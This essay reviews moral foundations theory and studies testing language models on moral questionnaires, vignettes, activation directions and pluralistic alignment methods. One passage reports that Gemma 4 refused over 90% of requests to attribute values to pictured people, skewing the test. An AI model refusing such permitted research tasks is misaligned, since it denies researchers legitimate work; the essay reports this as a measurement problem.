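In a 2011 neuroscientific critique, Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that the theory's claims about innateness were too vague. Moral foundations theorists had described the foundations as innate modules, or specialized mental mechanisms. The critics asked what evidence from genetics, brain research or child development supported this. They pointed out that a universal concern need not be innate, which Graham and colleagues accept. Suhler and Churchland also thought the theorists used "module" so loosely that it was hard to say which mental abilities would not count as one.

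Haidt and Joseph replied the same year that this standard would exclude almost every claim about innate psychology, because nobody can trace a complex trait from genes through brain circuits to behaviour. They said that by "innate" they meant only a first draft, and that the theory does not need strict modules. They added that anyone who dislikes the term can speak of a readiness to learn some concerns more easily than others.

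The reply makes the theory more plausible but less distinctive. Almost everyone agrees that children come prepared to learn something, so the remaining question is how much of that preparation is specific to loyalty, authority or purity. Twin studies cannot answer it because they estimate heritability, which concerns differences between people. Nearly everyone has two legs, and most exceptions result from accidents or illness, so the number of legs is innate but barely heritable. A concern with loyalty could likewise be innate but have a heritability of zero if it were equally strong in everyone. Conversely, finding that purity scores are heritable would not show that people evolved a mechanism specifically for purity, because genes that affect anxiety or disgust could produce the same result.

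In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) describes experiments in which newborns cried more when they heard another newborn cry than when they heard an equally loud artificial sound. Six-month-olds often leaned towards or touched a crying baby, and seldom became distressed themselves. These reactions appear before anyone can have taught the child a moral rule, so they are some evidence of an early predisposition to care.

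Other rules vary too much to be innate in detail. Nichols's example is marriage between first cousins, which is forbidden in parts of Korea and permitted in Saudi Arabia. In parts of south India, people may marry a cross-cousin, such as a mother's brother's child, but not a parallel cousin, such as a mother's sister's child. Children have to learn such distinctions, and theories differ on how. Associative theories explain the learning by repeated links between acts and unpleasant outcomes. Nativist theories add an innate faculty dedicated to learning morality. In statistical theories, children infer rules from examples, much as they learn what words mean.

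The statistical account can explain how a child learns a narrow rule that nobody states. Suppose a girl in south India hears of four forbidden marriages, all between parallel cousins, and that parallel and cross cousins are equally common. If the rule forbade marriage between any cousins, the chance that all four examples would involve parallel cousins is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. If it forbade only marriage between parallel cousins, the chance is 1. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1. Under this "size principle", when several rules fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support.

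A child who learns this way needs no innate idea of cousins, but the calculation does not explain why she feels that breaking the rule is wrong, or why she cares about it more than her sister does. Learning accounts therefore explain the content of moral rules better than their weight. Early sympathy is a likely starting point for care, but nobody has identified an equally clear one for authority and purity, so learning probably plays a larger role in those two.

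### How fixed is one person's weight?

Measurement error alone makes it unsafe to treat a person's questionnaire profile as a set of constants. On MFQ-2, purity scores have an average reliability of about .82, and people within a nation typically differ from its average by about 0.8 points. A single score therefore has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way on a five-point scale. The same person could answer twice, with no change in outlook, and get scores almost a full point apart. Averaging several surveys would give a better estimate, but only if the person's concern for purity stays fairly stable between them.

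The weights could still change even if they were substantially heritable. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries as children ate better. Similarly, even if the binding foundations are 66% heritable among today's twins, a religious revival or a new school system could raise or lower everyone's scores.

Whether politics shapes people's moral foundations or the reverse matters most when politics changes. In either case, a person's political position can be used to guess their authority score. But if people adjust their moral answers to their party, a profile measured before the party changes its position on, say, policing may become out of date as its supporters follow. If the foundations come first, those supporters should keep their scores and some should leave the party. A survey that measured both before and after such a change, with equally reliable scales,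 would be a better test than another survey taken when party positions are stable.

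## Language models given the same tests

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text. It has no genes or childhood, so any moral weights it shows must come from that text and from developers' later training to make it helpful and safe. Researchers can give it the same questionnaires and vignettes they give people, and can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

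A language model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's. If one model rates betrayal more mildly than another, it may give loyalty less weight, use the rating scale differently, or be reacting to the wording of the prompt. Any of these could also explain a difference between two people, but a model can write in the voice of almost anyone, so it is less clear whose outlook its answers express.

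*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies that found both resemblance to people and inconsistency. In results first published in 2023, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues found that larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave models both MFQ-1 and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and found that the principles the models endorsed often did not match their verdicts on cases. People's MFQ-1 scores also predict their verdicts only moderately. A model's endorsement scores therefore cannot substitute for its judgement coefficients.

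### Milder ratings for disloyalty

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Grok-3. Kirgis sent each vignette in a separate request, so one answer could not influence the next. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, as the original American participants had done.

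Kirgis compared the two sets of ratings with a difference score:

*difference score* = average of (*model's rating* − *average human rating*) over a foundation's vignettes

A score of −0.5 on loyalty means the model rated disloyal acts half a point less wrong than people did. The models differed most from people on loyalty. They rated disloyal acts as less wrong, and OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. On average, models also rated violations of authority and purity as less wrong than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong.

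Models are harsher than people on care and milder on loyalty, which is fairly good evidence that their weights differ, at least on these vignettes. A difference score alone would not show this. People gave the odd but innocent acts an average rating of 0.2, while most models rated them at about 0. A model that rated everything 0.2 points lower than people would have negative difference scores throughout but the same judgement coefficients. A uniform shift like this would not make models harsher on one foundation and milder on another.

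It is less clear that this weight is on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that disloyal acts in the vignettes often involve honesty, which developers deliberately encourage in models. An employee who jokes to competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but also frank. If a model rates him less harshly for being frank, a researcher who codes only the disloyalty will underestimate the model's loyalty coefficient.

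Models that rated disloyalty harshly also tended to rate breaches of authority and purity harshly, as expected if those three foundations form a binding group. But care ratings also rose with authority and purity ratings, and had no strong relationship with fairness ratings. Much of this pattern could arise because some models rate nearly everything more harshly than others do.

Kirgis then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of ratings on which models differ most, and plotted each model as a point. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They gave lower ratings to violations of loyalty and authority and higher ratings to violations of care, fairness and liberty. Abdulhai's team had reported the opposite trend for earlier models. Memorization is unlikely to explain Kirgis's result. The vignettes have been public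 since 2015, so models may have seen the human ratings in training, but copying them would bring a model closer to the human average.

The human average is a narrow standard because the original participants were all Americans aged 18 to 40, although Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative. A model could move away from this group and closer to people in a less traditional country. The newest models Kirgis tested are well over a year old, so these results cannot show whether the trend has continued.

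### Models in 19 national roles

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked models to answer MFQ-2 as a person from each of the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues had surveyed. The study used a small and a large version of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, with between 7 billion and 123 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The prompt gave only the task and the person's origin, and each model answered 50 times per nation.

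Llama 3.1 8B's national averages were closer together than the human ones, especially on loyalty and authority. Münker calls this compressed variation. Mistral 7B's averages were more spread out, but were shifted away from the human averages for every nation.

Münker also tested whether the national roles changed the answers to each item by more than the random variation between repetitions. They did on 2 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the spread in Mistral's averages was therefore probably noise. Münker concludes that models often fail to distinguish cultures, but Qwen 2.5 7B clearly responded to the role, whether or not it responded correctly.

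Larger models were not consistently closer to the human answers. The large Mistral model was much closer than the small one, with a reported mean difference of 1.04 instead of 3.49, but the small Qwen model was closer than the large one, at 0.82 against 1.14. These figures are useful only for ranking the models, because some of the reported differences are too large to be averages on a scale from 1 to 5. For Japan, the reported mean difference is 2.97 across all the models and 4.34 for Llama 3.3 70B, yet always choosing the answer furthest from the Japanese average would give a difference of only about 2.3 points per foundation.

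Japan's poor match may also reflect response style more than moral weights. Japanese respondents gave unusually low ratings on nearly every foundation. Without using any information about either country, a program that answered 4 to every item would miss Egypt's averages by about 0.3 points and Japan's by about 1.3. Comparing relative scores would help settle this.

The 50 repetitions vary because the program picks its words partly at random, so they do not represent 50 people. Llama 3.3 70B gave identical answers to several items every time. If a model always gave one answer for Egypt and another for Japan, differences between nations would account for 100% of the variation in its answers, compared with about 31% for purity among people. A model can therefore reproduce every national average and still be useless for simulating a population if it does not reproduce the variation within each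 nation.

### Estimates, invented people and pictures

Researchers can also ask a model to predict other people's answers. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions for 48 nations with survey answers from about 90,000 people. The predictions were more accurate for Western societies than for others, and especially inaccurate for the Middle East. In a preprint of the same research, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, several versions of GPT overestimated how much the average person values some foundations, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity.

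Estimating other people's answers tests a model's knowledge of those people rather than its own moral weights, in the way that an atheist can know how important purity is to a devout neighbour. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers suspected that the training text contains too little about some cultures and that models fill the gaps with patterns from Western societies. Response style may explain part of the error but not all of it, because the estimates were too high for care and too low for purity.

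Giving a model more detail than a nationality might produce better simulations. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) chose ten cultural variables from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. They had the model gpt-oss-20B write a short biography for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of answers. A model then answered value surveys in the role of each invented person. Its answers were secular and favoured self-expression when it had no role, but across the roles they covered a much wider range than the averages of real countries do.

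Greco and colleagues attribute the wide range to expected differences between individuals. But their design uses one biography for every combination, however rare it is in real life, so the range does not describe any real population. Some of the patterns are also circular. When the researchers told the model that a person was very happy and trusted others, it gave matching answers to survey questions about happiness and trust.

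The team also gave MFQ-2 to a model in these roles and compared its scores with those another model had inferred from the cultural variables. Agreement between the two would show that models link religion and purity in similar ways, but not that people do. Checking whether people make the same link would require real people's answers to both sets of questions.

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) uses pictures as the cultural cue. The researchers showed models images of the same person in different settings, such as a church, a mosque or a Shinto shrine, and asked what that person's values were. GPT-5.4 then sorted the answers by moral foundation. Qwen2.5-VL produced more care-related values for people in a church, and more values related to loyalty and purity for people in a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine.

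At least 98% of the apparent cultural sensitivity of LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo-7B was noise. In most of the tests, LLaVA-v1.6's answers changed more between cultural settings than any other model's, but they changed nearly as much when the setting stayed the same. Persona studies need to check for this kind of noise, because a model that answers erratically can look culturally flexible.

Howard and colleagues also compared the attributed values with human surveys and found that several models reversed the relationship between socioeconomic status and authority that appears in the World Values Survey. For this comparison, three models matched the survey's questions to foundations. The resulting national scores agreed closely with MFQ-2 on loyalty, authority and purity in the 15 countries that both surveys covered, with rank correlations of at least .84. The scores for the other foundations agreed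 poorly, so the team dropped them. The World Values Survey may therefore be a usable substitute for MFQ-2 on the binding foundations, but not on care or fairness.

The newest models tested were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Gemma refused more than 90% of the time to attribute values to the people pictured. Refusals are a growing problem for such tests because the remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

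### Changing the language

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested whether language models treat the same dilemma consistently in English and Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine of the thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Ernie 4.5, judged every dilemma in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

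The table shows how much the share of condemning verdicts changed, on average, when the researchers changed one language and kept the other fixed.

| What changed | English-origin dilemmas | Chinese-origin dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Language of the written reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

Most models were more lenient when both languages were Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate changed by less than 3 points when either language changed, while Ernie's changed by more than 20 when the reasoning language changed. Up to 19% of Claude's individual verdicts still differed between conditions, but they changed in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the overall rate.

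To see whether the weights had changed, Li and colleagues fitted a version of the weighted-sum model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the model condemns the person telling the story, and each *x* is how strongly a moral concern features in that story. Changing the language mostly changed *a*, the general severity. If *a* falls by 0.4, a 50% chance of condemnation drops to 40%, but a 95% chance drops only to 93%. Close cases therefore change most, even if every weight stays the same.

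The order of the *b*s was similar across languages, with an average rank correlation of .88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' priorities stay the same across languages while the harshness of their judgments varies. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. With seven coefficients, about three neighbouring pairs can swap places at a correlation of .88, and coefficients can change in size without changing order. The *x*s also came from five language models, which agreed poorly with human annotators about purity.

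Even the change in severity may have little to do with culture. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English. Among the models that mostly followed it, changing the reasoning language still had 1.6 times as much effect as changing the story's language in the Chinese-origin dilemmas.

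Separating family authority from institutional authority also made predictions of the verdicts on the stories more accurate. The Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about institutions. MFQ-2 treats authority as a single concern, although a person could easily respect their parents and distrust the state.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish in *One Model, Many Morals*. They tested 13 open (downloadable) models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Using translated dilemmas, they estimated how the moral words in a scenario predicted whether a model would call the act permissible. Care words predicted permission in four of the six languages, and the other coefficients varied widely. In Hindi, for instance, loyalty words strongly predicted permission (+1.15) and purity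 words predicted the opposite (−1.58).

These scores came from a translated word list that does not distinguish loyal acts from disloyal ones, so they do not show that Hindi-speaking models value loyalty. The models also seem to perform worse on moral dilemmas in some languages. On dilemmas written and judged by native speakers, their agreement with the majority verdict, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), was .75 in English and .32 in Hindi. Differences in the coefficients can therefore come from misunderstood stories as easily as from different values.

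In a second test, Farid and colleagues checked whether the MFQ-2 scores of the native speakers who had judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. The scores rarely did, and care was not a significant predictor in any language. This is weak evidence against cultural adaptation, because the models were apparently given only the dilemma and no information about these speakers.

### Finding a foundation inside a model

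Researchers can partly avoid these problems by looking at how a model processes moral text. Each layer of a model represents the text processed so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations of 14 models. These were two versions each of seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, one from before and one from after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They expanded the vignettes to about 200 per foundation with help from another model, GPT-5 mini, and human experts checked the results.

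To find the direction for purity in a given layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Feed in the purity vignettes, record the activations at the last word of each, and average them.
2. Do the same with vignettes about harmless breaches of social norms.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and rescale the result to a length of 1.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for the purity vignettes and (1, 1) for the social norm vignettes. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (2, 3) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. A higher score means the text is more like the purity vignettes in the ways they differ from the social norm vignettes.

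Yu and colleagues checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, keeping only posts with a single confident label. In every raw model, posts about a foundation scored higher on the matching direction than non-moral posts did, so the distinctions arise before any training as an assistant. But the separation was modest. In the typical raw model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer that separated the posts best.

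Later training changed directions that already existed. For example, care became easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five foundations became harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B. Assistants therefore differ partly because their developers train them differently, as Kirgis suspected from the ratings.

Yu and colleagues also broke the directions into smaller features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few patterns that are easier to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features related to care included one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. People's ratings of the vignettes also divide care this way.

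### Loyalty, authority and purity

The researchers next measured how well a model's directions separate posts about one foundation from posts about another, in standard deviations of the scores. The gap between loyalty and authority was small in all 14 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.27. Purity was distinct in 12 of them. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between purity and authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

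This does not match the division into individualizing and binding foundations. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewarding compliance in training pulls fairness, loyalty and authority together. But loyalty and authority also nearly coincide in the seven raw models, so training as an assistant cannot be the main cause. The Reddit posts may partly explain the overlap, since people often write about nations, leaders and duty together. A model that fails to separate those posts may still be able to distinguish betraying a friend from disobeying a boss.

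In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used another method on three raw models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE. The study paired moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length and topic, and trained a simple classifier for each foundation to tell them apart. Each classifier's coefficients give a direction in the space of activations. The table shows the cosines of the angles between these directions in a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

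| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .26 | | | | |
| Liberty | .22 | .24 | | | |
| Loyalty | .25 | .29 | .32 | | |
| Authority | .19 | .29 | .32 | .33 | |
| Purity | .23 | .20 | .25 | .24 | .30 |

Loyalty and authority are again the closest pair, but their cosine of .33, an angle of about 71 degrees, means they are far from identical. Purity is not isolated here. Care and purity formed the most consistent group, appearing together in 10 of the 16 layers. Because the cosines are so similar, small changes can rearrange the groups, so neither this pairing nor the isolation of purity in Yu's models can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

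All the cosines are positive, so the six directions have something in common. The cosines averaged .26, compared with .01 for six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense, that Reblitz-Richardson tested in the same way. The shared part may represent moral relevance, but it may also represent emotional tone, since moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones and the study did not control for that.

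Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the division into individualizing and binding foundations, but the test could not have confirmed one. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted split had a 1 in 10 probability of fitting best by chance, above the usual threshold of 1 in 20 for statistical significance.

A comparison within OLMo-2 7B gives reason for caution about both studies. Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions again from 30 of the original vignettes. For the same foundation, the cosine between the old and new directions was only .07 to .21. Directions for different foundations computed from the same set of sentences were more alike, with an average cosine of about .4 or higher. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, but the directions clearly depend heavily on which sentences a researcher chooses, just as questionnaire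 results depend on the choice of items.

### Shifting the activations

Yu and colleagues tested whether each direction affects a model's answers about a topic or only lets researchers recognize the topic. While a model answered MFQ-2, they added a multiple of each direction to the activations, at seven strengths ranging from -20% to 20% of the activations' typical size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching endorsement score rose or fell almost in proportion to the change.

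The researchers searched through a model's layers for one that responded in this way, which makes the count of 68 less impressive. The effects also varied in size. At full strength, the slopes reported for Mistral 7B imply a change of about 0.5 points on the five-point scale for the assistant but only 0.03 for the raw model. A change that small would rarely alter a written answer, and it is visible only because the researchers calculated each score from the probabilities of all five possible answers.

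A higher care score after a push along the care direction could mean a greater weight on care or more agreement with any statement. The result would be stronger if the other foundations' scores stayed the same. A further experiment by Yu and colleagues helps a little to separate these explanations. They pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a different values questionnaire, using relative scores to rule out general agreement. They expected concern for others to rise and attachment to tradition and conformity to fall. The scores changed as expected in 76% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But several of the measures overlapped, and political self-placement moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

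The pushes did little damage to general ability, lowering scores on a standard knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the team checked. So the directions influence some moral answers, but nobody has shown that they act as judgement coefficients. Showing this would require pushing a model along the purity direction and finding that its judgements of impure acts become harsher while its judgements of cruelty and cheating stay the same.

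### Moral pluralism or a record of how people write

Yu and colleagues conclude that the separate directions support pluralism about human morality over accounts based on harm alone, but in an appendix they warn against reading the relations between the foundations as a test of the theory. The warning is more convincing than the conclusion, because a model needs to represent any distinction that helps it predict words, and people use different words for corpses, cheating and treason. Such a distinction need not be a foundation of the mind. Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers, for example, distinguished past from present tense perfectly.

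Supporters of dyadic morality can therefore accept all of these results, because their claim is about why people condemn betrayal and impurity, not whether people describe the two in the same way. The shared part of the six directions could be perceived harm, but it could equally be emotional tone. A better test would measure how much harm a model attributes to each act, then check whether steering the model along the purity direction changes its verdict when the attributed harm stays the same. That result would still describe only the model, so a similar experiment on people would be needed.

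Researchers also decide in advance how many directions to look for. Six labels produce six directions, much as six sets of questionnaire items produce six factors. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences without any labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, with a best agreement of .03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers can find the foundations in the model, but its activations for moral text don't group mainly by foundation.

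In OLMo-2 1B, the directions formed within the first 5,000 steps of training, before anyone had trained the model to behave well. When Farid and colleagues traced OLMo-2 32B's English answers to moral questions back to its training data, only about 3% of the words matched passages there, so the model was not simply repeating its training text. A learner with no innate moral concerns can therefore pick up the difference between care, loyalty and purity from language alone. This weakens any argument that children must be born with these distinctions to make them. It does not show that children learn them this way, since a model is trained on far more text than a child will ever hear, and the people who wrote that text may have had innate moral concerns.

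## Building a model of moral judgement from a distribution of weights

Anyone who builds a model of moral judgement has to decide whose weights to use. The options are one average set for everybody, one set for each culture, or a distribution over individuals. A distribution makes it possible to predict the whole spread of people's verdicts (distributional modelling) instead of the average or majority verdict.

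### One act, three predictions

Suppose half the people in a population have judgement coefficients of .8 for care and .2 for purity, and the other half have .3 and .7. An act gains one unit of care and violates purity by one unit. Training surgeons on unclaimed corpses might be an example. Each person's approval is the care gained minus the purity violated, multiplied by their coefficients:

- the care-minded half: .8 − .2 = +.6
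- the purity-minded half: .3 − .7 = −.4

The average coefficients are .55 and .45, so a person with average weights would approve at +.1. A model with only these weights predicts that everyone mildly approves. In fact, the population is split evenly between approval and disapproval, and nobody's approval is close to +.1.

When approval is a weighted sum, average weights always give the average rating. They can fail to predict yes-or-no verdicts, because a strong approval and a weak one both count as a yes, but they work when nearly everyone is on the same side. If the act gained three units of care, the two halves would score +2.2 and +.2, and all three designs would correctly predict approval.

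Suppose two nations are equal in size, and care-minded people make up 70% of one and 30% of the other. The table shows how many people each design predicts will approve of the original act.

| | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +.3 | −.1 |
| Approval predicted from one average set | 100% | 100% |
| Approval predicted from national sets | 100% | 0% |
| Approval predicted from the distribution | 70% | 30% |

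National sets of weights correctly predict which way each nation leans but are wrong about 30% of the people in each. Just 16% of the variation in the coefficients is between these two nations, which is within the range for MFQ-2 endorsement scores (10% to 31%). Nations can therefore lean in opposite directions even when most of the disagreement is between people of the same nation.

In the 19-nation survey, someone guessing a stranger's purity score from the overall average would typically be wrong by about 0.97 points. Using the average for the stranger's nation instead reduces the error to 0.81. For care, the error falls only from 0.81 to 0.75. Surveying more people in each nation would hardly help, because the remaining error comes from differences between people in the same nation. National profiles can therefore describe typical attitudes in a place, but they can't predict what a particular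 person will say or show how divided the public is.

Drawing each weight independently would produce the wrong combinations, as it would for Canadians' authority and purity scores. In the example, a quarter of the simulated people would have weights of .8 for care and .7 for purity, and another quarter would have .3 for care and .2 for purity. Both groups would score +.1 and so approve, raising predicted approval from 50% to 75%. A bell curve with the right average and spread of approval scores would predict 58%. Predicting the split correctly requires data on individuals, including which weights occur together in the same person.

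### The same choice in language models

AI researchers face this choice when they decide what a language model should imitate. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses a single standard, built from 251,334 judgements of everyday behaviour labelled by moral foundation. Each judgement is scored from −2 to 2 and comes with an agreement score from 0 to 4. The paper divides the first score by 2 and the second by 4, then multiplies the results to get the strength of the judgement. An act judged −1 with full agreement counts as a violation of strength 0.5, and so does an act judged −2 with an agreement score of 2. The standard therefore can't distinguish a minor wrong that everyone recognizes from a serious one that people dispute.

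*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is closer to using one set of weights per culture. Its models adopt a particular perspective, or the majority perspective of a demographic group, and choose the single most likely answer, so such a model would approve every time in Nation A.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named the alternatives in 2024, as *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) recounts. A *steerable* model takes on a requested perspective. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a target population does. An *Overton* model presents the full range of reasonable answers in one response.

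### Models agree with people when people agree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models reproduce the spread of human verdicts. They collected posts from the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, where commenters judge the poster's behaviour and usually give a reason. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma.

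GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts in neutral language so that models would be less likely to recognize them. The researchers kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma the researchers calculated:

*gap* = |*share of people who found the behaviour acceptable* − *share of the model's answers that did*|

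The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from all the models reduced it to 22. Models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pooled answers, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

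A program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points on these dilemmas, and so would one that tossed a coin, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%. The GPT models, with the same average gap, behaved more like the majority program, doing well when most people agreed and badly when people were divided. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

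Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help. The gap was 29 points, or 27 when the researchers inferred age, gender and political leaning from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit. Like nationality, these labels may give too little information about a person's weights.

Pooling several models is also a poor substitute for a varied population. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made almost identical choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of .99 to 1.00 between every pair. The answers of 47 people varied far more.

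### A narrower range of reasons

Russo's team also compared the reasons people and models gave. A language model extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions from these reasons, and the researchers reduced them to 60 values using a clustering algorithm, GPT-4o-mini and five human annotators. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. The two top-ten lists shared nine values, so the difference is mainly in how concentrated the mentions were. Autonomy, the most common value on both lists, accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

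Entropy measures this variety over all the values instead of only the top ten. If *p*₁ to *p*₆₀ are the shares of the 60 values in the reasons given for a dilemma, normalized entropy is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₆₀ log *p*₆₀) / log 60

*H* is 0 if the same value appears in every reason and 1 if all 60 values are equally common. A value that never appears adds nothing to the sum. The average *H* was .57 for people, which is about what ten equally common values would give, and .46 for models, which is about what six or seven would give.

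Some of the difference may come from the method. The human reasons for a dilemma come from about 32 writers, each with their own vocabulary, and a program that misreads slang could find values that aren't there. Frequent mentions also don't show that a value has a high weight. Still, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the strongest models agreed closely with majority verdicts but gave systematically different reasons from people. Such a model could misjudge a new case where its reasons and people's reasons support different verdicts.

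### Sampling values from a Dirichlet distribution

To make models' answers more varied, Russo and colleagues gave them a different set of values for each answer. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. Calculate each value's share of the mentions in people's reasons across the whole dataset. These 60 shares form the overall profile.
2. For each topic, draw a topic profile from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the overall profile.
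3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgements, draw 32 value profiles from its topic profile. Each gives a few values, such as three, importance scores that add up to 1.
4. Put each profile in a separate prompt, and tell the model to judge the dilemma by it.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people.

For a dilemma about paying a brother's university fees, one profile might emphasize family and responsibility, and another might emphasize autonomy. The profiles do not show how commenters voted. The model could in principle give its usual verdict for every profile and change only its reasons.

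A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. A number called the concentration, *α*, controls how far the draws stray from the centre. If a value's average share is *g*, the standard deviation of its share is:

√(*g*(1 − *g*) / (*α* + 1))

Autonomy has an average share of 5.5%. With *α* at 10, the setting the researchers chose, its share typically varies by about 7 percentage points between draws. It varies by about 16 points if *α* is 1 and about 3 points if *α* is 50.

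The method reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divided dilemmas. The share of mentions that went to the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and entropy rose from .46 to .52. The published version, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), adds a test on 300 new dilemmas, in which the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

The result for new dilemmas is the fairest estimate, because the researchers apparently chose the best setting of *α* using the same dilemmas on which they report the 8-point gap. The gain depends heavily on that setting. On the original dilemmas, the gap was 18.2 points with *α* at 1, 13.7 at 5, 8.0 at 10, 11.6 at 20 and 14.2 at 50.

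This sensitivity is also puzzling. In the textbook version of the method, a value's estimated share within a topic combines the overall profile with counts from that topic:

*share* = (*α* × *overall share* + *mentions of the value*) / (*α* + *all mentions*)

If honesty has an overall share of 3.5% but accounts for 200 of 1,000 mentions in one topic, its estimated share in that topic is 19.8% when *α* is 10 and 19.7% when *α* is 20. Such a small change should hardly affect the verdicts. The researchers may have drawn the topic profiles mostly at random around the overall profile, so it is unclear how much the topics contribute to the improvement.

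The 5-point gap in divided dilemmas is also surprisingly small. Even if a model's chance of approving equalled the human share, the approval rate across 32 random answers would differ from that share by about 7 points on average. Averaging over several runs could explain the smaller gap.

Profiles based on the moral foundations did not improve on the other methods. In one version, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to one of six foundations (including liberty). The other version used a dictionary of moral words. The researchers conclude that the foundations are too broad to guide a model well. This result counts against using the foundations for this purpose, but nobody measured the commenters' own foundation scores, which might still predict their verdicts.

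Another drawback of a Dirichlet distribution is that it makes any two moral weights negatively correlated, so it cannot represent a population in which people who give loyalty a larger share than average also tend to give authority a larger share. A hierarchical model can represent this pattern if it estimates each correlation from data.

### What Reddit verdicts leave out

The forum's users are mostly English speakers who enjoy judging strangers' disputes, and Russo and colleagues warn that the data probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. The method can reproduce disagreement among these users, but it has not been shown to reproduce disagreement in Egypt or Japan. People also choose which disputes to post, so acts that everyone condemns, or that people are too ashamed to describe, are probably rare in the data.

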